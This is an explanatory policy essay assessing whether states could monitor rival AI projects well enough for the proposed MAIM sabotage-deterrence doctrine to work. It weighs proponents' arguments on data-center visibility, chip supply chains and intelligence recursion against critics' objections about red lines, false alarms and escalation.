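# Could States See Enough of Rival AI Projects to Deter Them by Threat of Sabotage?

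## The sabotage proposal and the intelligence it needs

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which great powers refrain from seeking dominance through artificial intelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage any such project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also proposed keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands and staying competitive in chips and military AI, but critics have mostly argued about the sabotage.

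The authors want to prevent a destabilizing race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which no one has yet built. As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI does a growing share of the leading developers' research. Those developers also have stronger models they have not released.

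All of this runs on compute, the computing capacity of specialized AI chips. Developers use it to build models, which is called training, and to run finished ones, which is called inference. Much of the argument about what rivals can see depends on this distinction, because the same chips can do both.

### Why a rival's success might frighten a state

According to the summary of the proposal in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep or lose control of it, and both outcomes endanger its rivals.

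If the state keeps control, its rivals have to fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they could no longer resist, even with nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes in its definition that the leading state can hold its position indefinitely. The paper uses the term "trampling" for what foreign governments would dread most, which is the leading state using its advantage against their country's survival.

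The second fear is that a state loses control of its AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that this would give allies as much reason for alarm as enemies. They also doubt that promises would calm anyone, and write that Russian leaders would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. Such assurances also do nothing about loss of control, since no government can promise how a system it no longer controls will behave.

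Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Chinese developers trailed American ones by only about six months in early 2025, which does not sound decisive. Under the proposal, such a lead could become decisive through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a large population of AIs designs the next generation. AI that assists human researchers, as today's models do, does not count. If research ran at machine speed, a gap of a few months could become a very wide gap in capability. If two rivals instead reached superintelligence at about the same time, they would have much less reason to attack each other, at least over the first of the two fears.

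Even so, many specialists doubt that the lead would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across a broad range of tasks) would not let its owner safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. He argues that the defender has too many cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and disconnected networks, and that the attacker could never test its plan. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, none of which would give any state hegemony.

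Even if Fearon and Mazarr are right about the technology, that doesn't settle how governments will behave. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. A government that believes its rival is months from dominance has the same motive to attack whether or not it is right. That belief seems uncommon so far. In Mazarr's reading, American officials are confident they can stay ahead, and Chinese experts see a gradual contest with no moment of strategic defeat in view.

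### The threat and its ladder

*Refining MAIM* (2025) defines deterrence as imposing a cost on some action to make it less attractive. David Abecassis wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of such systems. The deterring state sets a red line, here the rival's activity that would trigger sabotage, and threatens a cost for crossing it. Some threats work by punishment, as when governments promise sanctions after an invasion. MAIM relies first on denial, the threat that rivals will wreck a project before completion, so that a government that spends billions on it gains nothing.

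Each side both makes this threat and faces it. In an ordinary race, a state tries to slow its adversary while speeding up itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes both sides slowing down under mutual deterrence.

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the means of interference as a ladder, from the quietest to the most violent:

1. espionage against the rival's AI projects;
2. covert sabotage;
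3. overt cyberattack;
4. physical attack on data centers;
5. wider hostilities, including against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MIRI gives two reasons to escalate slowly. Milder methods give the rival a chance to back down, and the attacker, who cannot be sure they will work, has to try them to learn whether it needs harsher ones. Espionage is the mildest method on the list, and it also supplies the knowledge that would justify every harsher step.

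The lower rungs may not remain available. If developers learned to protect their projects well against cyberattack and covert sabotage, only missiles would remain, a situation *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. Better security would also keep out the spies on the first rung, so a state could lose its milder options and its view of the rival's project at the same time.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to a more basic objection from the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. A state loses its program whether it halts or presses on and is sabotaged, so why would it halt? Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because it pushes that state toward less risky methods and diverts resources from research to protection. If the state still digs in and refuses to talk, its rivals learn something about its intentions. This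 is a fair answer, but it implies that the threat may only slow a determined racer. It also assumes that rivals can watch the racer closely enough to notice which methods it has chosen.

### How the scheme differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, clear visibility of incoming missiles, certainty about who fired them, and forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. They judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven and that the other three are in doubt.

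Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison with MAD is unfair, and they have a good case on part of it. MAD relies on retaliation, while MAIM relies on pre-emption, which they compare to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program before it produces a weapon. A state that plans to sabotage a project early does not need forces that could survive an attack by it. The victim also doesn't need to be able to identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project deters either way.

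MAIM needs a clear red line and a clear view of the rival's work more than MAD does. A nuclear power can deter a rival while knowing little about what its scientists are doing this month, as long as its own weapons would survive an attack and allow it to retaliate. A state relying on sabotage has to act before the danger arrives. Mazarr complains that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, where peace came from the inability of either side to strike first with success. Even if one rejects his verdict, the inversion shifts the burden of deterrence from weapons to intelligence services.

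Mueller distinguishes pre-emptive attacks, made just before the adversary strikes, from preventive ones, made because fighting later looks worse. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of pre-emption, but most sabotage under MAIM would be preventive in Mueller's sense, because the rival would be doing research at the time and might have no plan to attack anyone. The distinction affects how heavy the intelligence burden is, because a pre-emptive strike requires evidence that the adversary is preparing to attack, whereas the case for a preventive one rests partly on a forecast of what the research will produce and what the rival will do with it.

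The forecast also has to come in time. The response window is the time between a rival crossing a red line and the point when it is too late to stop it. Within that window, the watching state has to notice the crossing, decide what to do, and climb the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a recursion would take months to years, while MIRI thinks it could happen too fast to be detected in time.

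### Description or recommendation

MAIM refers to two claims, which critics say the original paper conflated. The first is descriptive: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and rivals have strong reasons to do it. They put this more cautiously in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expect MAIM to become the default. The second claim is normative. It holds that, whatever the situation now, states should keep their AI projects open to sabotage by one another and make the arrangement more stable by discussing red lines, building data centers away from cities and accepting some inspection.

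Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the descriptive claim into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. Chinese leaders must expect near-total disempowerment if the US alone gets superintelligence, which he thinks about 70% likely. Given that, China must act, and with enough effect to delay American AI by at least six months (60%). Given both, the US must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplied together:

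0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

These are one analyst's rough probability estimates, and a modest change in any of them changes the product considerably. They still show how much has to go right. The third step looks especially hard to judge because, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), no US office is yet responsible for extending American deterrence to threats against AI, including sabotage. If Washington has not worked out how it would respond to an attack on its data centers, Beijing can hardly predict that response.

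If MAIM describes the present, states must already see enough of rival projects through their own efforts, such as spying and satellites. As a recommendation, MAIM can also rely on rivals' help through verification, which means checking a rival's declared conduct by agreed means such as inspection. A stranger form of help is not giving AI developers the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals can still see their work. Delaney lists this as an option for those who favor MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the narrow range of security that results, strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for other governments to follow progress and interfere with it.

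### What an intelligence service would have to find out

Hendrycks and his colleagues think rivals can see a great deal, partly because the data centers are large. But seeing a building answers only some of the questions a government would ask its intelligence service before risking an attack, and one it would ask afterward.

- Does a project exist? A government needs to know that somebody is making a serious attempt at superintelligence, whether a company, a ministry or both together.
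- Where is it? The work may sit in one large data center or in several, and the researchers may be somewhere else again.
- How capable are its models? Published models are a poor guide, because the developer may hold better ones in reserve.
- What is the developer using them for? One set of chips can answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI researchers.
- How soon does it become dangerous? The length of the response window depends on the answer.
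- Did the sabotage work? The attacker must decide whether to stop or to climb another rung.

Outside observers have the most evidence about the first two. Heavy computing leaves a compute signature, the outwardly visible signs of buildings, cooling equipment, power supply and chip purchases. To compare sites or countries, analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, a unit of compute equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The total gives a rough upper limit on what a project could do, but doesn't show what it is doing.

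The questions about capability and timing are hard even for insiders to answer. MIRI points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after training ends. A foreign intelligence service has to make the same judgments with less information.

The proposal's fairness depends on whether states can tell what a rival's data centers are used for. It therefore calls for states to be able to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services.

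The last question, whether the sabotage worked, gets less attention than it should. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong, so an apparently successful attack may delay them only briefly. The same essay cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of the machines within its reach. An attacker that misjudges the result may escalate unnecessarily after a success or leave a working project alone after a failure.

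A state can make two kinds of mistakes on any of the first five questions, and Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example of each. In a false alarm, a state mistakes harmless activity for a bid for dominance. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The US sabotages the project, and China may retaliate. In a missed warning, a state fails to see a real bid. Arnold's example is that US spy agencies do not notice that Chinese developers have put a powerful new model architecture to use, so the US does nothing and China reaches superintelligence first. Whether the threat of sabotage stabilizes the rivalry or provokes conflict depends largely on how often a state can expect each error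 and which it fears more.

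## The case that rivals can see enough

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that governments could see enough of a rival's AI work to make a threat of sabotage believable. They do not claim that governments can already follow that work in detail. They argue that serious AI projects are huge, expensive and badly guarded, give off a lot of heat, and depend on a handful of suppliers, and that intelligence services already have reason to watch them. Outsiders can check most of these claims. Hendrycks and his co-authors also predict that a state tempted to race will hesitate if it merely expects to be discovered, and that rivals in a standoff based on threats of sabotage will come to show each other more. Nobody can check these predictions until governments are in that position.

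### Why a large project is hard to hide

Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Published figures support the claims about cost and heat. Fortune (2026) reports prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per H100 chip, so the chips alone for a cluster of 100,000 cost $2.5 billion to $4 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of such a cluster at about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use, and nearly all of it becomes heat that the operator has to remove. Fortune describes new AI sites as having giant cooling towers, sitting near power plants because the existing grid cannot supply enough electricity, and needing construction crews that can number in the thousands for many months.

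Hendrycks said on a 2025 podcast that no country could now repeat the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. The episode, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), is from the legal and security site Lawfare. He said satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. They would notice the missing researchers even if the data center were hidden, because few people can lead this kind of work and a rival's intelligence service can learn their names.

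His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, suggested blowing a hole in a mountain and putting the data center there. The proponents estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build, and say insiders and hackers could still get at it. A data center that takes two years to build on the surface would take six to ten underground. American and Chinese developers are only months apart, so one that built underground could expect to lose the race.

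Defending against sabotage takes time and effort that a developer would otherwise spend on competing. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the most important point, and it matters more to the argument than any single fact about concrete or cooling. They only have to show that concealment would slow down a state in a hurry too much, not that it is impossible.

Operators of ordinary data centers agree that building underground is awkward. According to TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*, enlarging such a site is often not feasible unless its designers planned for expansion from the start, and having few entrances complicates construction and maintenance. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, calls them an expensive solution, but wrote the article because drone strikes on several Amazon Web Services facilities had renewed the industry's discussion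 of bunkers. Attacks give owners a reason to pay the extra cost, as would a standing threat of sabotage. The estimate of three to five times comes from the proponents themselves, and engineers could test it against real projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that data centers are too big and hot to bury as protection from missiles, but that doesn't show they are hard to hide. Hiding one may be easier than protecting it, because a data center that looks like an ordinary building doesn't have to be underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares ways to hide enough computing for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It rates disguise as an ordinary industrial building as the easiest, ahead of mines and excavated cavities and far ahead of the seabed, because equipment arrives in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without drawing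 attention.

Power is the obvious difficulty in hiding a data center, though perhaps not a decisive one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers concealment relatively straightforward at any scale for an operator that generates its own electricity off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might generate enough in secret. Rivals can still look for buildings that appear normal from above but draw an abnormal amount of power, and they can use seismic sensors to pick up underground activity, although they may need further evidence to tell a data center from some other excavation.

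The premise that nobody can hide a large project is solid for today's largest commercial projects, whose owners aren't trying to hide them. It is weaker for a determined state working at a smaller scale. Hendrycks's example was a trillion-dollar site, and the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster cost less than 0.5% of that. Even the number of data centers that aren't hidden is poorly known outside governments. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. That estimate probably leaves out many Chinese ones.

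### Lax security, few suppliers and routine spying

Spies might learn what satellites can't see. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most developers as "remarkably lax", which leaves their information open to any well-resourced state. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the United States is "basically an open book" on AI and that he expects this to last. He said that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, and that companies would lose much of their workforce through measures such as dismissing Chinese researchers or requiring security clearances.

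*Against racing to AGI* includes the opposite forecast. State-backed projects would plausibly have much higher security standards, and a developer with enough capable AIs could use them to fix software flaws until even a well-funded foreign intelligence service struggled to get in. The two forecasts concern projects with different owners. A company that competes for staff and customers has good reason to tolerate leaks, while a government that has taken over the work and fears sabotage has much less. Lax security can therefore be verified today, but security could tighten at about the time a state would most want to rely on its being lax.

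The narrow chip supply chain is a stronger premise. Hendrycks said on the podcast that Western-allied countries account for more than 90% of the value added in making AI chips, and that the chain ends in Taiwan. He and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A state could slow a rival's project this way even if it had lost track of where the research was happening or how far it had got. But the rival would keep the chips it had already installed, and those might be enough to finish the project. Some countries are also more exposed to a cutoff than others. Hendrycks and Schmidt, writing in Time, call American dependence on Taiwan a glaring vulnerability.

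Some critics, including Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis, doubt that governments have the foresight to act against a rival's AI program. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is intelligence services' job to spy on a rival's technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when little is at stake, so no president has to believe in superintelligence before the spying begins. They also say that many American national security analysts already understand the strategic argument, and that one should assume Chinese analysts do too.

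This is plausible, though outsiders can confirm only part of it because the services don't publish what they collect. But a service can have the mandate and still do the job badly, and the proponents themselves call for more surveillance. Hendrycks and Schmidt want the US to enhance its surveillance of adversaries' AI programs. More than a year later, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, was still urging American agencies to improve their collection on foreign AI development and to develop ways of monitoring computing abroad without the other side's cooperation.

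### Why they expect to notice a recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an intelligence recursion, and they think it would be hard to miss. Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues the example of a developer with about 200 researchers that suddenly gains 100,000 AI researchers, all world class and working at 100 times human speed. Running that many copies would take a great deal of compute, in data centers that rivals are probably already watching. It would also change what the human staff do each day, and Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that the original proposal lists the professional activities of developers' scientists among the things to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a recursion would take months to years, so these signs would have time to build up.

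The American companies have also announced their plans to automate AI research, so a foreign government doesn't need a spy to learn what they intend. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, on what automated research could do, and say that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have since estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" it.

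But it is much easier to notice that research is becoming more automated than to notice that it has become fully autonomous. Even analysts who can run the released models themselves disagree about whether capability growth has changed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows faster growth with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent speedup in its benchmarks as of August 2026. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, it is doubtful that either side's intelligence could establish when a recursive loop had begun. A government-run project that expected sabotage would also have no reason to announce its plans as the companies do.

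### What deterrence needs to know

Suppose that rivals do see only part of the picture. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can still work, because it acts on the racing state's perception of risk. The question for a government thinking of racing is how likely its project is to be found and wrecked. If it puts the chance of discovery in time at 70%, and the chance that sabotage would then succeed at 70%, the odds of finishing are

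1 − (0.70 × 0.70) = 0.51

or about even. Its rivals' spies may in fact be doing much worse than that. The racing government can't know, and its uncertainty works in their favor.

How strongly an even chance of failure would deter a government depends on the stakes. Few governments would put tens of billions of dollars into an ordinary project with those odds, but a leader who expects success to bring dominance, or fears that a rival will get there first, might accept the gamble. If that leader goes ahead, rivals can no longer rely on bluffing. They would need to know enough about the project to find the right targets and judge when to act.

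For the same reason, Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage deters even without attribution, meaning proof of who did it. A state must know who sabotaged its project to retaliate, but it suffers the loss either way. Anonymity may even strengthen the threat, because a saboteur that expects to escape blame has less to fear from retaliation, so a racing state should think it more likely to act.

The racing state would also have to worry about several governments watching it at once, including concerned allies. If three governments each had an independent 40% chance of spotting a project, the probability that at least one would spot it would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The true figure would be lower, because all three would be looking at much the same evidence and would tend to miss the same things, but it would still be higher than 40%.

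I think the argument about attribution succeeds for the harshest sabotage and is weaker for the mildest.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect early, limited sabotage to warn the racing state that it has crossed a line. This works only if the racing state recognizes that the failure was deliberate and identifies which of its activities provoked it. Hardware often breaks down in large training runs, so engineers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault and miss the warning. A state that wants such limited sabotage to be understood may have to give up some of its anonymity.

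### From standoff to openness

Arnold argued that poor observation could undermine MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that rivals may see poorly and that this makes conflict more likely, but they argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They think that without cooperative measures, rational states would escalate anyway, and that poor visibility would make them do so sooner. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. They are right that poor visibility is dangerous under any policy, but that doesn't settle whether an announced threat of sabotage makes it more or less dangerous.

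Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would make rival projects easier to see over time. States would rather have some visibility into each other's projects, and some leverage over them, than an all-out race that each side treats as a national emergency. Wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them, and sabotage would give them a way to stop them. Inspections could later supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would set up such a system without a strong reason, and they expect deterrence to provide one.

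Hendrycks mentioned the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. It let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but its history is less encouraging than he implied. President Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955 and the Soviet Union refused. Governments signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended, and the United States left it in 2020, followed by Russia in 2021. The arms control agreements of 1972 are a better precedent, because Washington and Moscow promised during the Cold War not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. But by then both had missile submarines that could survive an attack, so being watched posed little danger to them. Under MAIM, a state that opened its AI projects to rivals would be helping them find what they had threatened to sabotage.

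## The case that rivals cannot see enough

Critics mostly accept that today's large data centers are easy to find. They doubt that a government could learn from the buildings how close a rival is to superintelligence, or learn it early enough and with enough confidence to justify sabotage. They made this case over the course of 2025, from a RAND commentary in March to a review by Delaney in December. Better intelligence could answer these doubts, but the critics also raised objections that would hold even if intelligence were perfect.

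### Four ways to misread a rival

In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes four problems with observing a rival's AI work: progress is hard to measure, it is fast, development is dispersed, and spying itself raises tensions. Each problem can lead to a false alarm, a missed warning or both.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang emphasize tracking compute, chips and data centers. These reveal little about new algorithms, model architectures or ways of learning from data more efficiently, which Arnold thinks could matter as much. A state that relies on chip counts can raise a false alarm when a rival buys chips for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a warning when a rival gets much more out of the chips it already has, as the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to do with its R1 model in January 2025. Arnold proposes tracking more things, including algorithms, talent and energy. But a government can learn little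 about a rival's unpublished algorithms without having people inside the developer or hacking it, so his proposal would require more of the spying that he considers dangerous.

Faster AI progress makes every measure less useful. Arnold worries that a developer could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before its rivals clearly understood what had happened. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a fast takeoff to superintelligence that would last minutes, hours or days. A government that received a fragmentary report of such a breakthrough could wait for better information and risk missing a real warning, or attack at once and risk acting on a false alarm. Arnold thinks fear would make an attack more likely, especially because each side would expect the other to reason the same way. A competent intelligence service would have several chances to notice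 a recursion that took a year, but no service could cope with one that took a week, whatever it was watching.

Dispersed development gives the service too much to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers working on frontier models, some of them spread over several sites, and more in allied countries. A service with limited staff may miss a warning because it was concentrating on the wrong developer. Watching all of them has a cost too, because each one is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a service watches 12 developers and has a 5% chance each year of misreading any one of them as making a bid for dominance. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

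1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

The 5% is only an illustration, but even a fairly careful service would raise false alarms regularly if it watched enough targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, once AI development needs less centralized computing. Arnold replies that the tools don't exist yet and might arrive only after someone has passed the dangerous threshold. Arnold may be overstating the problem for now. Delaney points out that compute is still very centralized, so most of the dozen could not attempt a recursion without using data centers their rivals already know about.

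Spying can also cause false alarms and missed warnings. A spy close enough to judge a rival's progress is usually close enough to steal its methods, so the rival may reasonably mistake the spying for an attempt to win the race. The rival would probably also tighten its security, which makes missed warnings more likely. Arnold also expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information so that it looks further behind than it is. The other side misses a warning if the deception works, and if it discovers the deception, it has little reason to believe later reassuring evidence, even when that evidence is true.

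A Cold War incident shows how collecting intelligence can go wrong. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 plane sampling the air for debris from Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles took off to protect it. Neither government had intended the encounter. According to *Against racing to AGI*, a standoff over AI would share the central danger that someone always fails to get the message.

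### Seven conditions for a working threat

Abecassis, writing for MIRI, started from deterrence theory rather than the practice of spying. He listed seven conditions a deterrent threat must meet, drawing partly on earlier work by Mazarr. Only one mentions monitoring, but a poor view of the rival would make three others harder to meet.

| Condition | Does it depend on monitoring? |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot get what it wants without crossing the red line | No. It depends on how AI develops. |
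| The deterring state can monitor the red line | Yes, entirely. |
| It can communicate the red line clearly | Hardly. A state can announce a line that it cannot check. |
| Its capability to carry out the threat is credible | Partly. It has to find the right targets and learn whether the sabotage worked. |
| Its will to carry out the threat is credible | Partly. Leaders hesitate to attack on doubtful evidence. |
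| The threatened cost outweighs the expected gain | Partly. A rival that expects to escape notice will discount the cost. |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | No. It depends on the rival's leaders. |

Abecassis thinks MAIM's major flaw is that it lacks a clear red line that others can monitor. He argues that if the line is an intelligence recursion, as MAIM's proponents suggest, other states would have very little margin to notice a rival crossing it and respond.

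Abecassis thinks that drawing the red line earlier, at models capable of automated research, would fail too, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that aims only to build the best programming model on the market will probably also end up with a better AI researcher. A foreign intelligence service looking for a dangerous project would find an ordinary commercial product. The red line would then have to cover most frontier development, although the proposal is supposed to leave room for safe progress. A rival could also approach any such line in steps too small to justify an attack. The proponents suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which Abecassis calls circular because the threat depends on a red line that states can already monitor.

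Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. This is a good argument against demanding precision, but it doesn't help much with monitoring, because everyone would know within minutes if an attack shut down the grid. A vague threshold can work when the damage is plain to see, but an intelligence recursion might not be so visible.

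### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with seven features of nuclear deterrence. They find that the AI case lacks a clear red line, clear visibility, clear attribution and a shared understanding of how the standoff works. They are unsure whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology.

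They write that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear strike to serve as a red line. If the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence, China has no obvious point at which to respond.

Their entry on visibility makes two claims. The first is that a state might hide a project by putting data centers underground or spreading the computing over many sites. The second is that even if a state worked in the open, its rivals might be unable to judge how dangerous its AI was. The second claim is more damaging because it would hold even if the proponents were right about heat, cost and the difficulty of concealment. A satellite image can show that a data center draws 130 megawatts, but not whether its model can find a way through another country's air defenses.

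Early warning of missiles was never perfect either. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Missiles take about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so a false alarm cannot last much longer than that. A mistaken belief that a rival is secretly close to superintelligence could last for years, and no particular event would correct it.

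As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a scheme of pre-emption resembles the effort to stop Iran's nuclear program more than the standoff between Washington and Moscow. Wildeford and Delaney say in a footnote that for countries the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as nuclear-weapon states, the red line is building a bomb, and that this line is also quite clear and visible. They are right that it is much clearer than anything in AI. Inspectors with access can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and physicists know roughly how much enrichment a weapon needs. Nobody has a comparable measurement for how close a model is to replacing human researchers.

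One defender of the proposal, commenting under the essay, agreed that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. But the commenter thought neither was a serious problem yet, while developers' security was terrible and there were few frontier data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja also want MAIM to last only "some years", until states can move to something easier to verify. So rivals would need to see well only for a limited time, but that time includes the years when AI research becomes automated, when a government would have most to hide.

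### Attacks on poor intelligence

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that nobody would know when a rival's program had reached the critical moment. They expect that each side would therefore examine the other's work with near paranoia and would very likely misread it. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which either side might attack too early. Mazarr has since added that he finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war.

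These two claims are in tension. If the evidence is too weak to justify a war, cautious leaders won't attack, so the threat isn't credible. But if the balance is on a hair trigger, leaders will attack even on weak evidence, which makes the threat both credible and dangerous. Both claims can be true only if leaders behave differently in calm years and in a crisis. MAIM would then deter very little while both sides were calm, and become dangerous once one of them was frightened. That is a plausible account of how governments behave, and it is worse for the proposal than either claim alone.

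Governments have attacked on thin evidence before. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, believing that it was involved in making nerve gas. The case rested largely on a soil sample, and outside experts soon disputed it. Like a data center, the factory could have served either a peaceful or a military purpose. But Sudan could not hit back, and fear of retaliation would make leaders demand better evidence before firing missiles at China or the United States. That fear would restrain them much less from covert sabotage, so the warning about poor intelligence applies most to the lower rungs of the ladder, where mistakes are less dangerous.

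### Objections that better spying would not answer

Some of the critics' arguments would survive even if rivals could see everything.

The RAND researchers doubt that states have the means to deter rivals by sabotage. In Mazarr's summary, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, and that a delay won't deter a government that believes its survival depends on getting there first. To be strong enough, the threat might have to extend to targets outside AI. It would then be a threat of punishment, which he considers much more likely to get out of control.

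Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can deter rivals from sabotaging its AI projects. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney also says that China's long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike on the US that Americans would know to be non-nuclear. Americans could mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one, and better Chinese intelligence about American AI would not prevent that mistake.

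Rehman and his co-authors also call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defense. This dispute over legitimacy has practical consequences, because most countries now treat training an AI model as normal and would treat a missile strike on a data center as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney think these attitudes would have to change before MAIM could work.

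### Whether the race is to blame

Proponents of MAIM mainly reply to the charge of poor intelligence by arguing that MAIM does not cause the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that bad visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that states would drift toward early or mistaken attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

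Other work on the AI race gives MAIM's defenders some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to tip into war. *Against racing to AGI* makes a philosophical case that both deterrence and a race raise the risk of escalation. So to show that MAIM is a bad idea, a critic has to compare it with what would happen otherwise, not just list the ways intelligence might fail.

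The reply answers only part of the charge. Frightened states might attack each other over false alarms even without MAIM, but under MAIM they would also have contingency plans, practiced methods and a public doctrine that made sabotage respectable, so a given misreading would be more likely to end in an attack. However, the attack would probably start at a low level of escalation, and the states might already have discussed their red lines, which should prevent some misreadings. More frequent but milder attacks could be better or worse than fewer severe ones, depending on how often mild attacks escalate.

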